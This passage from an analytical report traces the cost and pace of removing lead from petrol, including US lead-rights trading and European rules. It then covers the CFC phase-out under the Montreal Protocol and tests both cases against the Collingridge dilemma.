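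An observer in 1980 therefore had good reason to expect the removal of lead to be slow, because the cheap method depended on waiting for old cars to wear out. The observer had much less reason to think it unaffordable. Other countries had also gone further than Britain. West Germany had limited lead to 0.15 grams per litre since 1976, and American oil companies had had to offer unleaded petrol since 1974.

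## What removing lead from petrol cost and how long it took

In 1984 American refiners could make unleaded petrol for about two cents a gallon more than leaded, when a gallon sold for a little over a dollar. The makers of lead additives had predicted a far higher cost. However, removing nearly all the lead from American petrol took about fourteen years, and a complete ban took another eight.

### How the American limits tightened

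The phase-out began with rules on other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required American carmakers to cut carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides sharply, and General Motors decided to fit catalytic converters. A converter has a thin coating of platinum or a similar metal that speeds up the reactions that make exhaust gases less harmful. Lead settles on the metal and stops the gases from reaching it, so most new American cars from the 1975 model year needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required all but the smallest filling stations to sell it from July 1974. Carmakers had to fit fuel inlets that accepted only the nozzles of unleaded pumps.

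The EPA's medical officers wanted a separate limit on health grounds. The officers feared, according to Needleman and Gee, that lead would return if somebody found a substitute for platinum. In December 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of their petrol to 0.5 grams per US gallon (3.8 litres) within five years. A few days earlier, an industry advertisement in *The New York Times* had compared removing lead to pouring a million barrels of oil a day down a manhole. The EPA put the figure at 30,000 barrels. The industry's figure was about 15% of all the petrol Americans used, and nearly twice the top of the European refiners' range that McEvoy relied on.

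Ethyl, DuPont and others fought the rule in court. They won at first, but an appeal court restored the rule in 1976. The EPA had planned to start limiting the lead refineries put in petrol in 1975, but delayed this until 1979.

| From | Limit (grams of lead per gallon) | Petrol covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 | Average of leaded and unleaded |
| November 1982 | 1.10 | Leaded only |
| July 1985 | 0.50 | Leaded only |
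| January 1986 | 0.10 | Leaded only |
| January 1996 | None allowed | All petrol for road vehicles |

The 1982 limit was stricter in the long run than the one before it, although it looks looser. The earlier limit applied to the average across all the petrol a refinery made, so a refinery making equal amounts of leaded and unleaded petrol could put 1 gram of lead in each leaded gallon. If unleaded grew to three-quarters of the same total output, the refinery could put in 2 grams and use as much lead as before, even as the old cars that needed leaded petrol disappeared. The 1982 limit applied only to leaded petrol, so lead use fell as those cars were scrapped.

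Most of the reduction came from this replacement of old cars. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes about 36% of the fall in lead use between 1979 and 1988 to the limits on refineries. But lead use fell more slowly than officials had expected. EPA (1985) reported that refiners were on course to use 35.7 billion grams in 1988, compared with the 21.4 billion forecast three years before the report. About one in six cars that needed unleaded petrol was running on leaded, which ruined its converter. Drivers used leaded mainly because it was about seven cents a gallon cheaper at the pump, a much larger difference than in refining cost. Filling stations may have kept the price of leaded low to attract customers.

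### The forecast of 1985

By 1984 the EPA wanted to cut the limit on lead in petrol by more than 90%, and its economists had to work out whether refiners could afford it. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) used a computer model of American refining with about 350 equations. The equations describe what each kind of refinery unit can make from a barrel of input and what the unit costs to run, so a computer can use them to find the cheapest way to meet demand for every oil product.

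The economists ran the model once with a limit of 1.10 grams and again with 0.10, and took the difference in cost as the cost of the rule. Some errors cancel out this way. If the model makes refineries look more flexible than they are, both totals will be too low, but the difference may be nearly right.

The estimated cost was $608 million in 1986, falling to $441 million in 1992 as fewer cars used leaded petrol. Americans bought about 100 billion gallons of petrol a year, so the 1986 figure comes to 0.6 cents a gallon, or 2 cents if spread over only the roughly 30 billion gallons that were still leaded.

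The cost was low largely because refiners had equipment to spare. They used half the capacity of their reformers under the old limit and would use two-thirds under the new one. In the model, refiners needed no new equipment until 1988. The estimate therefore covers only the last step and leaves out what refiners had already spent on making petrol with less lead, so it is a poor guide to the total cost of removing lead since 1974.

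Consultants for the Lead Industries Association estimated the 1988 cost at $995 million, about twice the EPA's estimate at the time. When the EPA's economists ran their own model with the consultants' assumptions, they got $1,016 million, so the two sides disagreed about assumptions and not about how refineries work. For example, the consultants assumed an annual charge of 27% for the use of new equipment, while the EPA assumed 15%. Even the consultants' figure came to only about one cent per gallon of petrol sold. The two sides disagreed about much less than they had at the time of the 1973 advertisement.

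The expected benefits were much larger than either estimate of the cost.

| Effect of the 0.10-gram limit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in men aged 40 to 59 | 5,897 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Children's medical care and remedial teaching | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| **Cost of refining** | **608** |

The largest benefit, from lower blood pressure, was also the least certain. The studies linking lead to blood pressure had only just appeared, and the EPA did not rely on them when it set the limit. Without that benefit, the total was still about three times the cost. Even with no health benefits, the estimated savings on maintenance exceeded the cost of the rule, because leaded petrol corroded exhaust pipes and fouled spark plugs.

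The British working party had expected lead-free petrol to cost much more, at £200 million a year. Spread over roughly 23 billion litres, that is almost 0.9p a litre, or 1.7 US cents at two dollars to the pound, compared with the American estimate of about 0.5 cents per litre of leaded petrol. But the British figure covered removing all the lead, from petrol that contained more of it per litre, and included redesigning engines and the extra fuel that less efficient engines would burn. The EPA left out the cost of redesigning engines because American carmakers had already designed new ones for unleaded petrol. American refineries were also better equipped to make high-octane petrol. The gap therefore does not show that the British estimate was wrong.

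### The worry about valve seats

The EPA stopped at 0.10 grams because some old engines might have needed lead to protect their valve seats. In track and laboratory tests, soft valve seats wore badly on unleaded petrol when engines ran for long periods at high speed or under heavy loads. One police fleet had trouble after only 10,000 to 15,000 miles.

Valve-seat wear was rare in ordinary use. The US Army switched about 7,600 vehicles and other machines to unleaded petrol in the 1970s and recorded three cases in three years. Ethyl, which had an incentive to find problems with unleaded petrol, compared 64 pairs of its employees' cars. Four cars on unleaded petrol and one on leaded needed new cylinder heads, but only six on unleaded needed valve repairs, compared with sixteen on leaded.

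The worry still mattered politically, particularly among farmers with old tractors. In December 1985 Congress told the EPA to report if the average lead content of leaded petrol fell below 0.2 grams. The EPA estimated that a complete ban in 1988 would cost refiners another $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million, but it kept the 0.10-gram limit. Hardly any leaded petrol was left when the ban came in 1996.

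### How refiners traded lead

From late 1982, a refinery could exceed the limit if it bought lead rights from another refinery that had used less than its share. Each right allowed the use of one gram of lead.

Suppose refineries A and B each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol, and the limit falls from 1.10 to 0.50 grams of lead per gallon. Each must remove 60 million grams. A has modern equipment and can remove a gram for 1 cent, while B's cost is 4 cents. Without trading, A spends $0.6 million and B spends $2.4 million. With trading, A can remove an extra 20 million grams for $0.2 million and sell the rights to B for 2 cents a gram, or $0.4 million. B then removes only 40 million grams. A is $0.2 million better off and B is $0.4 million better off, and together they use as much lead as they would without trading.

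In 1985 the EPA also let refiners save, or "bank", unused lead rights for later. A refiner that made 100,000 gallons in the spring of 1985, when the limit was 1.10 grams per gallon, could use 110,000 grams of lead. If it used only 100,000 grams, it could bank the other 10,000 and use them at any time until the end of 1987. The first cuts in lead were cheap and the last ones were expensive, so refiners benefited from making more of the cheap cuts early and putting off the expensive ones until they had installed new equipment.

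The EPA expected refiners to bank 9.1 billion grams and save $226 million, roughly a fifth of the cost of the rule over three years. They banked 10.6 billion, so the saving was probably larger. Newell and Rogers conclude that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody knows the exact amount, because the EPA did not collect the prices refiners charged for their rights. Traded rights rose from 7% of all the lead used in the third quarter of 1983 to more than half in the second quarter of 1987.

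The few prices that researchers found give a rough check on the 1985 forecast. Rights sold for less than 1 cent a gram before banking began and for 2 to 5 cents afterwards. Refiners make the cheapest cuts first and will not pay more for a right than it would cost them to remove another gram of lead. The price therefore shows roughly what the most expensive cuts cost, and most others cost less. Under the new limit, refiners had to remove about 38 billion grams in 1986. At 5 cents a gram, this would have cost $1.9 billion, or 2 cents for each gallon of petrol sold. At 2 cents a gram, it would have cost under $800 million. These figures make the EPA's $608 million plausible, though the true cost could have been two or three times as high.

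The industry's 1973 warning was much less accurate. At 1983 oil prices, a million barrels a day would have cost about $10 billion a year, or 10 cents a gallon. But refiners told the EPA in the mid-1980s that unleaded petrol cost them about 2 cents a gallon more to make than leaded, and they traded the two grades among themselves at a price difference of 2 to 2.5 cents.

### What refiners did instead

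In the final stage, refiners made up about 40% of the lost octane through isomerisation, which turns straight-chain molecules into branched ones, and about a third with other additives, chiefly MTBE. MTBE later leaked from storage tanks into groundwater, and several American states banned it. The estimates of refining costs do not include the cleanup.

Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, followed 378 American refineries from 1971 to 1995 to see when they installed isomerisation units. They estimated that when the rules on lead became 10% stricter, refineries became about 40% more likely to install one. Isomerisation had little use except to raise octane, and the lead rules could explain nearly all of its spread.

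Trading also affected which refineries bought the equipment. Large, complex refineries could install it more cheaply and were more likely to do so than small, simple ones, which tended to buy rights instead. This gap in adoption was wider in the years when the rules were flexible. Economists would expect this if trading directed investment to where it cost least. It does not show that trading increased total investment, and a uniform limit might have forced more refineries to buy the equipment, at a higher total cost.

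### Errors and fraud

Lead rights were valuable, and the EPA relied on refiners to report their own figures. GAO's *Vehicle Emissions* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, criticised the agency for not requiring any check on how much leaded petrol refiners made or the amount of lead they put in it. A refinery that exaggerated its output could claim rights it had not earned. At one company, employees overstated production for a year, which allowed the refinery to use about 300 million grams too much lead.

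The auditors examined 374 reports from the second quarter of 1985 and found errors in 35% of them. Left uncorrected, the errors would have created about 5 million grams of false rights. That is little compared with the 5 billion grams that refiners banked that quarter, so honest mistakes probably did little harm. Fraud was a more serious threat because arithmetic checks would not reveal it. By June 1986 the EPA had identified 25 possible violations of the banking rules but had not acted on any, because it had not yet decided on its penalties.

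Some of the trouble arose because the EPA had not foreseen who would participate. The number of companies filing reports rose from about 400 in December 1984 to about 900 six months later. Many of the newcomers were large service stations that mixed alcohol into leaded petrol, which lowered the lead content of each gallon and earned them rights they could sell. Alcohol was one of the alternatives to lead that the industry had dismissed in 1925. The EPA later began auditing refineries and in 1987 proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

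### Why some refiners came to favour tighter limits

Most refiners opposed the lead rules at first. They seemed about to get their way in August 1981, when the Reagan administration announced a review of the limits as part of its campaign against regulation, but fourteen months later the EPA made the limits stricter.

Loeb, in *Leading the Charge*, gives two reasons why the refiners changed their minds. The public firmly opposed weaker limits, and some refiners had already paid for equipment to make high-octane petrol without lead. If the government relaxed the rules, their competitors could go back to cheap lead and undercut them. These refiners also disliked the exemptions for small refineries, some of which could use up to 2.65 grams of lead per gallon when the limit for large ones was 0.5.

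Trading made the stricter limits easier for small refineries to accept, since they could buy rights from larger competitors instead of expensive equipment. It also gave the administration a market-based policy to cite. Many small refineries closed in these years, partly because of the lead limits and partly because the government had ended oil price and allocation controls that had favoured them.

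Collingridge expected firms to defend a technology they had invested in. American refiners did so until the first rules made some of them invest in its replacement, which changed their interests. A modest first limit can therefore weaken entrenchment even if it removes little of the harmful substance, provided firms expect the limit to last and invest accordingly.

### Germany, Britain and the countries that followed

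West Germany limited lead in petrol before the United States did. A 1971 law set the limit at 0.4 grams per litre from 1972 and 0.15 grams from 1976. *Historical review of European gasoline lead content regulations* (Hagner, 1999) reports that officials expected this to add about 2 pfennigs to the cost of a litre. Refiners who needed more time could apply for a temporary exemption, which cost them 1 to 2 pfennigs a litre.

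Concern about dying forests led Germany to the second step. Scientists blamed the damage partly on nitrogen oxides from cars, and the best way to reduce these was to fit catalytic converters, which needed unleaded petrol. The government made unleaded petrol cheaper by taxing it 7 pfennigs a litre less than leaded petrol in 1986. It also gave tax relief for low-emission cars. Some owners could save 911 to 1,638 marks in tax by making modifications that cost 450 to 750 marks. These incentives made the change popular with motorists, but taxpayers bore part of the cost.

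Hagner concludes that the lead rules' only effect on the German economy was on competition. Independent importers and medium-sized fuel traders lost ground, while carmakers that had already sold cars with converters in America gained. This is limited evidence of a low cost, because a few pfennigs a litre would hardly show in figures for a whole economy.

Britain moved later, deciding in 1981 to cut lead to 0.15 grams per litre. The health and environment ministries had argued for lead-free petrol but lost to transport, energy and the Treasury. In April 1983 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended that all new cars should run on lead-free petrol, and the government agreed within half an hour of the report's publication. An account in Needleman and Gee attributes this speed to a public campaign and an approaching election. Germany, which wanted catalytic converters, then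 supported Britain's push for less lead, and in 1985 the European Community required every member state to sell unleaded petrol by October 1989. The European Union banned leaded petrol from 2000, with extra time for a few countries.

Many poorer countries took longer. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost 50 years after the American rule of 1973.

### Whether latecomers paid less

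Countries that waited could buy equipment and cars that others had already developed. Kerr and Newell found that the real price of an isomerisation unit fell by about 30% between the early 1970s and 1995. Carmakers had first made catalytic converters for America and could then sell them in Europe.

European oil companies also lowered their forecasts. In *Assessment of the energy balances and economic consequences*, written for the industry's research body, CONCAWE, Kahsnitz, Arguile and colleagues (1983) estimated that Europe would need 44 extra tonnes of crude oil for every 1,000 tonnes of petrol if all its petrol were unleaded. A 1976 study had estimated 52. They also expected the best unleaded petrol to have an octane number of 94.5, up from 92 in the earlier study. They credited better refining methods, which high oil prices had encouraged.

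Kahsnitz and colleagues estimated that unleaded petrol would cost motorists an extra $19 per tonne, or about 1.4 cents a litre. That is a little less than the 1.7 cents implied by the British estimate of 1979, and adjusting for four years of high inflation would widen the gap. The comparison is rough, because they assumed refineries more modern than most in Europe at the time and left out the cost of changing engines. They also warned that unleaded petrol would contain more benzene, which might require further exhaust controls.

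So waiting probably made the change cheaper per litre of petrol. But part of the saving depended on other countries acting earlier, so not every country could have gained it by waiting. If the United States had put off its rules until 1985, carmakers would have had less experience with converters, and refiners would have had less reason to install isomerisation units.

### The fuel that still contains lead

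Small aircraft still use leaded petrol. The usual fuel for piston-engined aeroplanes has an octane number of 100 and may contain about 2 grams of lead per gallon, roughly twenty times the American limit for car petrol in 1986. High-performance engines need that octane number, aircraft stay in service for decades, and aviation authorities must approve any new fuel before pilots can use it.

The EPA formally found in October 2023 that lead from these aircraft endangers public health. But a 2024 federal law requires American airports that sold leaded fuel in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030, unless they first stock an approved unleaded fuel that suits nearly all piston aircraft. In Alaska, the requirement lasts until 2032. American law still protected the supply of leaded fuel to aircraft in late 2026, thirty years after banning it for cars.

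### What this means for the two versions

Leaded petrol is a clear counterexample to the strong version of the Collingridge dilemma. By 1973 nearly every car and refinery in the industrial world had adapted to lead, but governments still removed it, at a cost of a few cents a gallon. Even Britain, which had rejected lead-free petrol in 1981, agreed in 1985 to a European rule requiring its sale.

Catalytic converters made the phase-out easier. Because lead ruins them, carmakers had to build cars that ran on unleaded petrol, and these gradually replaced the older cars without any government having to pay for the change on health grounds alone. If someone had invented a converter that worked with leaded petrol, the phase-out might have come much later.

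The weak version is right that late control takes a long time. A ban in 1925 could have taken effect almost at once. After 1973, the United States took until about the end of 1987, when the last banked rights expired, to cut the lead in its petrol from some 200,000 tonnes a year to a few thousand. That is close to the thirteen years McEvoy thought Britain would need to replace its cars, so the forecasts of delay were much more accurate than the industry's forecast of cost.

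The weak version is harder to judge on cost. By rough figures for 1925, alcohol would have added between nothing and 3 cents a gallon, or up to about 17 cents in 1983 money. The late phase-out added about 2 cents a gallon in refining costs, plus whatever carmakers spent on new engines. An early ban would have spared refiners and carmakers from undoing fifty years of adaptation to lead, but motorists might have paid more for petrol, at least until refiners learned to make high-octane fuel cheaply without lead.

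## CFCs and the effect of few producers and ready substitutes

In 1987 the industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They ended nearly all of it by 1996, and developing countries followed by 2010. About twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and their customers found substitutes faster than almost anyone had forecast. If those substitutes did not already exist and companies developed them because governments were about to limit CFCs, then a lack of substitutes is a weaker reason to delay control.

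### What CFCs did

CFCs, or chlorofluorocarbons, are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Thomas Midgley, who had earlier discovered the lead additive for petrol, developed them as refrigerants with colleagues at General Motors in 1928. A refrigerator needs a fluid that evaporates at a low temperature, absorbing heat inside the cabinet. A compressor then squeezes the fluid until it condenses and releases the heat outside. Earlier refrigerators used ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. CFCs were nonflammable and only slightly poisonous.

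Manufacturers soon found other uses for CFCs, such as pushing deodorant and hairspray out of aerosol cans. CFC-11 formed the bubbles in foam plastics, and in rigid foam it stayed in the bubbles and insulated better than air. CFC-113 removed grease and soldering residue from circuit boards without damaging the plastic parts. In 1986 aerosols, foams and refrigeration each accounted for roughly a quarter of world CFC consumption, and solvents accounted for about a sixth.

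By Collingridge's criteria, some of these uses were much more entrenched than others. A company that fills spray cans can change the propellant without redesigning much else, but a refrigerator's compressor, seals and lubricating oil all have to suit the refrigerant. In the 1980s the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, the American industry's lobby group, said that Americans owned $135 billion of equipment that depended on CFCs.

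### How chlorine destroys ozone

CFCs are both useful and harmful because they hardly react with anything. Rain does not wash them out and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere over several years. There, ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms.

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms, and the ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. A chlorine atom destroys it in two steps:

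Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from ozone, then loses it to a free oxygen atom, forming ordinary oxygen. The chlorine can then react again, so it acts as a catalyst. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

Chlorine usually does no damage because it is bound up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not destroy ozone. But in the Antarctic winter, according to NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, a ring of wind encircles the continent and holds in air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. The two compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. Sunlight then splits the gas, which is why, according to NASA's *2026 Antarctic OMPS and MERRA-2 Ozone* (2026), the ozone hole starts to grow as the sun returns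 at the end of winter. The early forecasts did not include this cloud chemistry, so nobody predicted the hole.

### The first warning and the aerosol ban

In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs were accumulating in the air, that they would break down only in the stratosphere, and that the chlorine they released would destroy ozone there. Molina and Rowland had no measurements of ozone loss, but Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* that the damage had already begun.

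American consumers reacted before their government did, and sales of spray cans fell. In June 1975 the household products company S. C. Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans.

The ban cost little in this sector because substitutes were already on sale. Propane and butane are good propellants and were cheaper than CFCs, although companies had to protect their filling plants against fire. Other products, such as roll-on deodorants and pump sprays, needed no propellant.

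### Why control stalled

CFCs were harder to replace in their remaining uses. In 1980 the EPA proposed to cap total CFC production, and the producers and their customers formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it. The Reagan administration let the proposal lapse.

As chemists measured reaction rates more accurately, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. A government that waited for better knowledge in those years would have had good reason to think it had been right to wait.

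International talks made little progress either. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols, while the European Community wanted a worldwide limit on production capacity. Each side proposed what it had already done at home, and European producers had so much spare capacity that a capacity limit would not have affected them for years. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. By 1987 growth in non-aerosol uses had brought world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 almost back to its 1974 level of about 800,000 tonnes a year.

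In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third in the spring. The finding alarmed the public but did not settle the argument over CFCs, because some scientists blamed changes in the winds or the solar cycle. The negotiators in Montreal agreed to leave the hole out of their discussions until its cause was known. Aircraft flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987 provided the decisive evidence, and the scientists announced their results two weeks after the treaty was signed.

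### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the 1970s it argued that Molina and Rowland's theory was untested, but promised to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. It also spent about $15 million looking for substitutes. Its chemists identified several promising compounds, including HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine. They expected these to cost several times as much as CFCs, and around 1980 DuPont largely stopped the work.

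In September 1986 the Alliance said it would support international limits on the growth of CFCs, and DuPont went further, calling for a limit on worldwide emissions. The company said it could supply substitutes in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to pay for them. But in early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a NASA-led panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

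European officials suspected that DuPont had secretly developed a substitute and wanted a treaty to create a market for it. Edward Parson, who drew on this experience in his general case for the optimistic reading, rejects that story in his history of the negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). DuPont's competitors had access to similar chemistry, and none of the main replacements was ready for sale in 1986. DuPont had a more ordinary reason to want a treaty, which was that American producers might face limits that their foreign competitors would escape. An environmental group had sued the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs, and a court settlement required the agency to decide by late 1987 whether to do so.

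Limits on production could also raise producers' profits. Suppose a company makes a million kilograms of a CFC for $0.80 a kilogram and sells it for $1, earning $200,000. If governments halve every producer's output and scarcity raises the price to $3, the company earns $2.20 on each of 500,000 kilograms, or $1.1 million. The EPA expected American producers to gain billions of dollars from such price increases. Congress took part of the gain in 1990 with a tax that started at $1.37 a pound, more than most CFCs had previously cost, and rose over time.

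These incentives depended on the industry's structure. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could expect to sell the replacements. A firm that made only CFCs would have had more to lose. Having few producers helped the phase-out in 1986, when one company's decision could change the industry's position, but it had also helped the industry organise against the EPA in 1980.

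The years between these dates provide the best evidence on whether regulation produced the substitutes. DuPont worked on them when it expected regulation, largely stopped when the threat receded, and resumed when the threat returned. Its chemists knew about the molecules throughout, but the company had lacked customers willing to pay more for a product that cooled no better.

### How the Montreal Protocol works

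Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It limits both production and consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Limiting only production would have left importing countries without obligations, while limiting only consumption would have let producers keep expanding for export.

The treaty weights each chemical by how much ozone a kilogram of it destroys compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, for example, so 1,000 tonnes of it count as 800. Countries must cut the weighted total and can choose where to start. They could cut CFC use in spray cans first and in refrigerators later, much as American refiners could make the cheapest cuts in lead first.

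Members tightened the limits as substitutes improved.

| Agreed | CFC limit for industrial countries | CFC limit for developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from 1998 | Same cuts, ten years later |
| London, 1990 | Zero by 2000 | Zero by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero by 1996 | Zero by 2010 |

Two procedures made the treaty easier to tighten. Panels of scientists and engineers review the evidence at least every four years. Member countries can then vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the schedule for a chemical already in the treaty, and the decision binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each country must ratify. Parson credits the technical panels with much of the rapid tightening. Their members came largely from companies that used CFCs, so engineers who had solved a problem could tell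 the others, and governments learned which cuts were feasible.

Trade measures discouraged countries from staying out of the treaty. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and they stopped importing products from non-members that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that hoped to profit by making CFCs outside the treaty would have had few places to sell them.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person got ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join until the London meeting of 1990 set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay the extra cost of compliance, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Having few producers helped here too. In 1999 the Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants over the following decade.

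The treaty also exempts some uses. Asthma inhalers kept their CFC propellants until drug companies had tested replacements. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes that aircraft still carry halon 1301, a bromine compound that puts out fires, for lack of effective alternatives. Kilogram for kilogram, halon 1301 destroys about ten times as much ozone as CFC-11.

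### Where the substitutes came from

The electronics industry had seemed likely to be one of the hardest cases. CFC-113 cleaned circuit boards very well, and American military specifications, which many civilian manufacturers also followed, effectively required it. After 1987 the EPA, the Defense Department and electronics companies jointly tested the alternatives, and the military began to accept any method that cleaned well enough.

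Several quite different methods passed. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that it could clean boards with a solvent based on compounds from orange peel. Other companies used water. Some changed the soldering process so that it left almost no residue and the boards did not need cleaning. The Canadian manufacturer Northern Telecom spent about $1 million to eliminate CFC-113 and saved about $4 million on solvent and waste disposal.

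Much of this technology had been available before 1987, but hardly anyone had looked for it, because CFC-113 was cheap and worked. Chemical companies had little reason to suggest a process that needed no chemical. A survey of substitutes on the market in 1985 would therefore have underestimated what was possible. This is a problem for the conditional reading, which relies on conditions people can observe in advance.

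Replacing CFCs in refrigeration took more work. HFC-134a does not mix with the mineral oil that lubricated CFC compressors, so engineers had to find new oils and retest the seals and hoses. Chemical companies shared the cost of the toxicity tests, which took years. Carmakers began using HFC-134a in air conditioning in the early 1990s, and by the middle of the decade nearly all new air-conditioned cars used it.

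A simpler refrigerant had already been available. In 1993 the East German manufacturer Foron, with support from the environmental group Greenpeace, began selling refrigerators that used propane and butane. The larger German companies had said that such refrigerators would be dangerous, though a household refrigerator holds about as much gas as a few cigarette lighters, and they soon made them too. Chemical companies could patent ways of making HFC-134a but had little to gain from promoting butane, so a small number of producers may have directed the search for substitutes towards products they could sell.

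### What the phase-out cost

The EPA's cost forecasts fell as the phase-out progressed. In 1988 it expected a 50% cut to cost about $3.55 per kilogram of CFC avoided. By 1993 it expected complete elimination, several years earlier than first planned, to cost about $2.45 per kilogram, although one would normally expect the last half of a reduction to cost more than the first. The 1993 forecast rested largely on experience, because companies had already replaced so much of their CFC use.

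In *Falling Prices* (1997), the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank that generally favours regulation, compared forecast and outcome for car air conditioning. Carmakers had predicted in 1993 that replacing CFCs would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car. The later estimate was $40 to $400, well below even the lowest forecast.

Once production stopped, owners of older cars had to buy recycled or stockpiled CFC-12 at a much higher price or pay to convert their air conditioners, and smugglers brought the gas into the United States. But the treaty did not require anyone to replace working equipment, so most of the $135 billion stock of equipment stayed in use until it wore out.

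Asthma patients also paid more. The United States stopped sales of the most common CFC inhalers at the end of 2008. Cheap generic versions disappeared, and the replacements were under patent and controlled by a few companies. *The Impact of the US Food and Drug Administration Chlorofluorocarbon Ban* (Jena, Ho and colleagues, 2015) found that the average amount insured patients paid per prescription rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban.

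Environment Canada's *Global Benefits and Costs of the Montreal Protocol* (1997) estimated the protocol's worldwide cost between 1987 and 2060 at $235 billion, less than 1% of what the world economy produced in 1997. It valued the avoided damage to fisheries, crops and materials at $459 billion, excluding any health benefits.

The evidence gives mixed support to the weak version of Collingridge's claim. The 1978 aerosol ban was early compared with the treaty and saved money. A ban on CFC refrigerants in the same year would have been expensive, because HFC-134a was years from production. But the delay from 1980 to 1986 did little to reduce that cost, because waiting makes control cheaper only if someone is developing a substitute, and the largest producer had mostly stopped looking for one.

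### The faults of the substitutes

The first replacements for many uses were HCFCs, which resemble CFCs but contain hydrogen. The hydrogen makes them less stable, so most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. HCFC-22, the most common, destroys about 5.5% as much ozone per kilogram as CFC-11. Governments accepted HCFCs as a temporary measure, and developing countries may still make small amounts until 2040.

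HFCs contain no chlorine and do not directly destroy ozone, but they trap heat. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the UN office that administers the treaty, HFC consumption was growing by 10% to 15% a year in 2016. That year members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by 80% to 85% by the 2030s or 2040s, depending on the country. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat expects the cuts to avoid about 0.1°C of warming by 2050 and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

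The correction was quicker than the first one because the treaty, the panels and the Fund already existed, but it still requires money. During the negotiations, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported the technical panel's estimate that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the Fund for 2027 to 2029. Members settled on $695 million, including $335 million that the Ozone Secretariat counts as left over from earlier years.

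The newest refrigerants, called HFOs, break down within days or weeks and cause little warming, but factories make some of them from carbon tetrachloride, which destroys slightly more ozone than CFC-11. The treaty permits this because it exempts feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories convert into other products. When members accepted the exemption, experts expected only 0.5% of feedstocks to escape and their use to decline. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% typically escapes and report that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If the mix of chemicals had stayed the same, the higher loss rate and the growth in use would together make leakage about nineteen times what experts would have expected from feedstock use in 2000.

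Susan Solomon, who co-wrote the study and was an early investigator of the ozone hole, told MIT that these chemicals are "a bug in the system". The study projects that chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere outside the polar regions will return to their 1980 level in 2073 if the leakage rate stays the same, or in 2066 if factories cut the rate to 0.5%. In 2025, members postponed a decision on feedstocks.

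### Old equipment and illegal production

The CFCs in old refrigerators, air conditioners and building foam are still legal to own, and they leak out over decades. Specialists call this stock a bank. Technicians can recover gas from a refrigerator, but getting it out of foam means collecting the insulation and shredding it in a sealed plant. The Fund is now helping 127 developing countries to list their banks and plan how to collect or destroy them.

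Banks of CFCs in old foam also made cheating harder to detect. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. Reported production was close to zero, and old foam should have been leaking less each year. Chinese foam companies then admitted to investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Measurements from South Korea and Japan showed that at least 40% to 60% of the increase came from eastern China.

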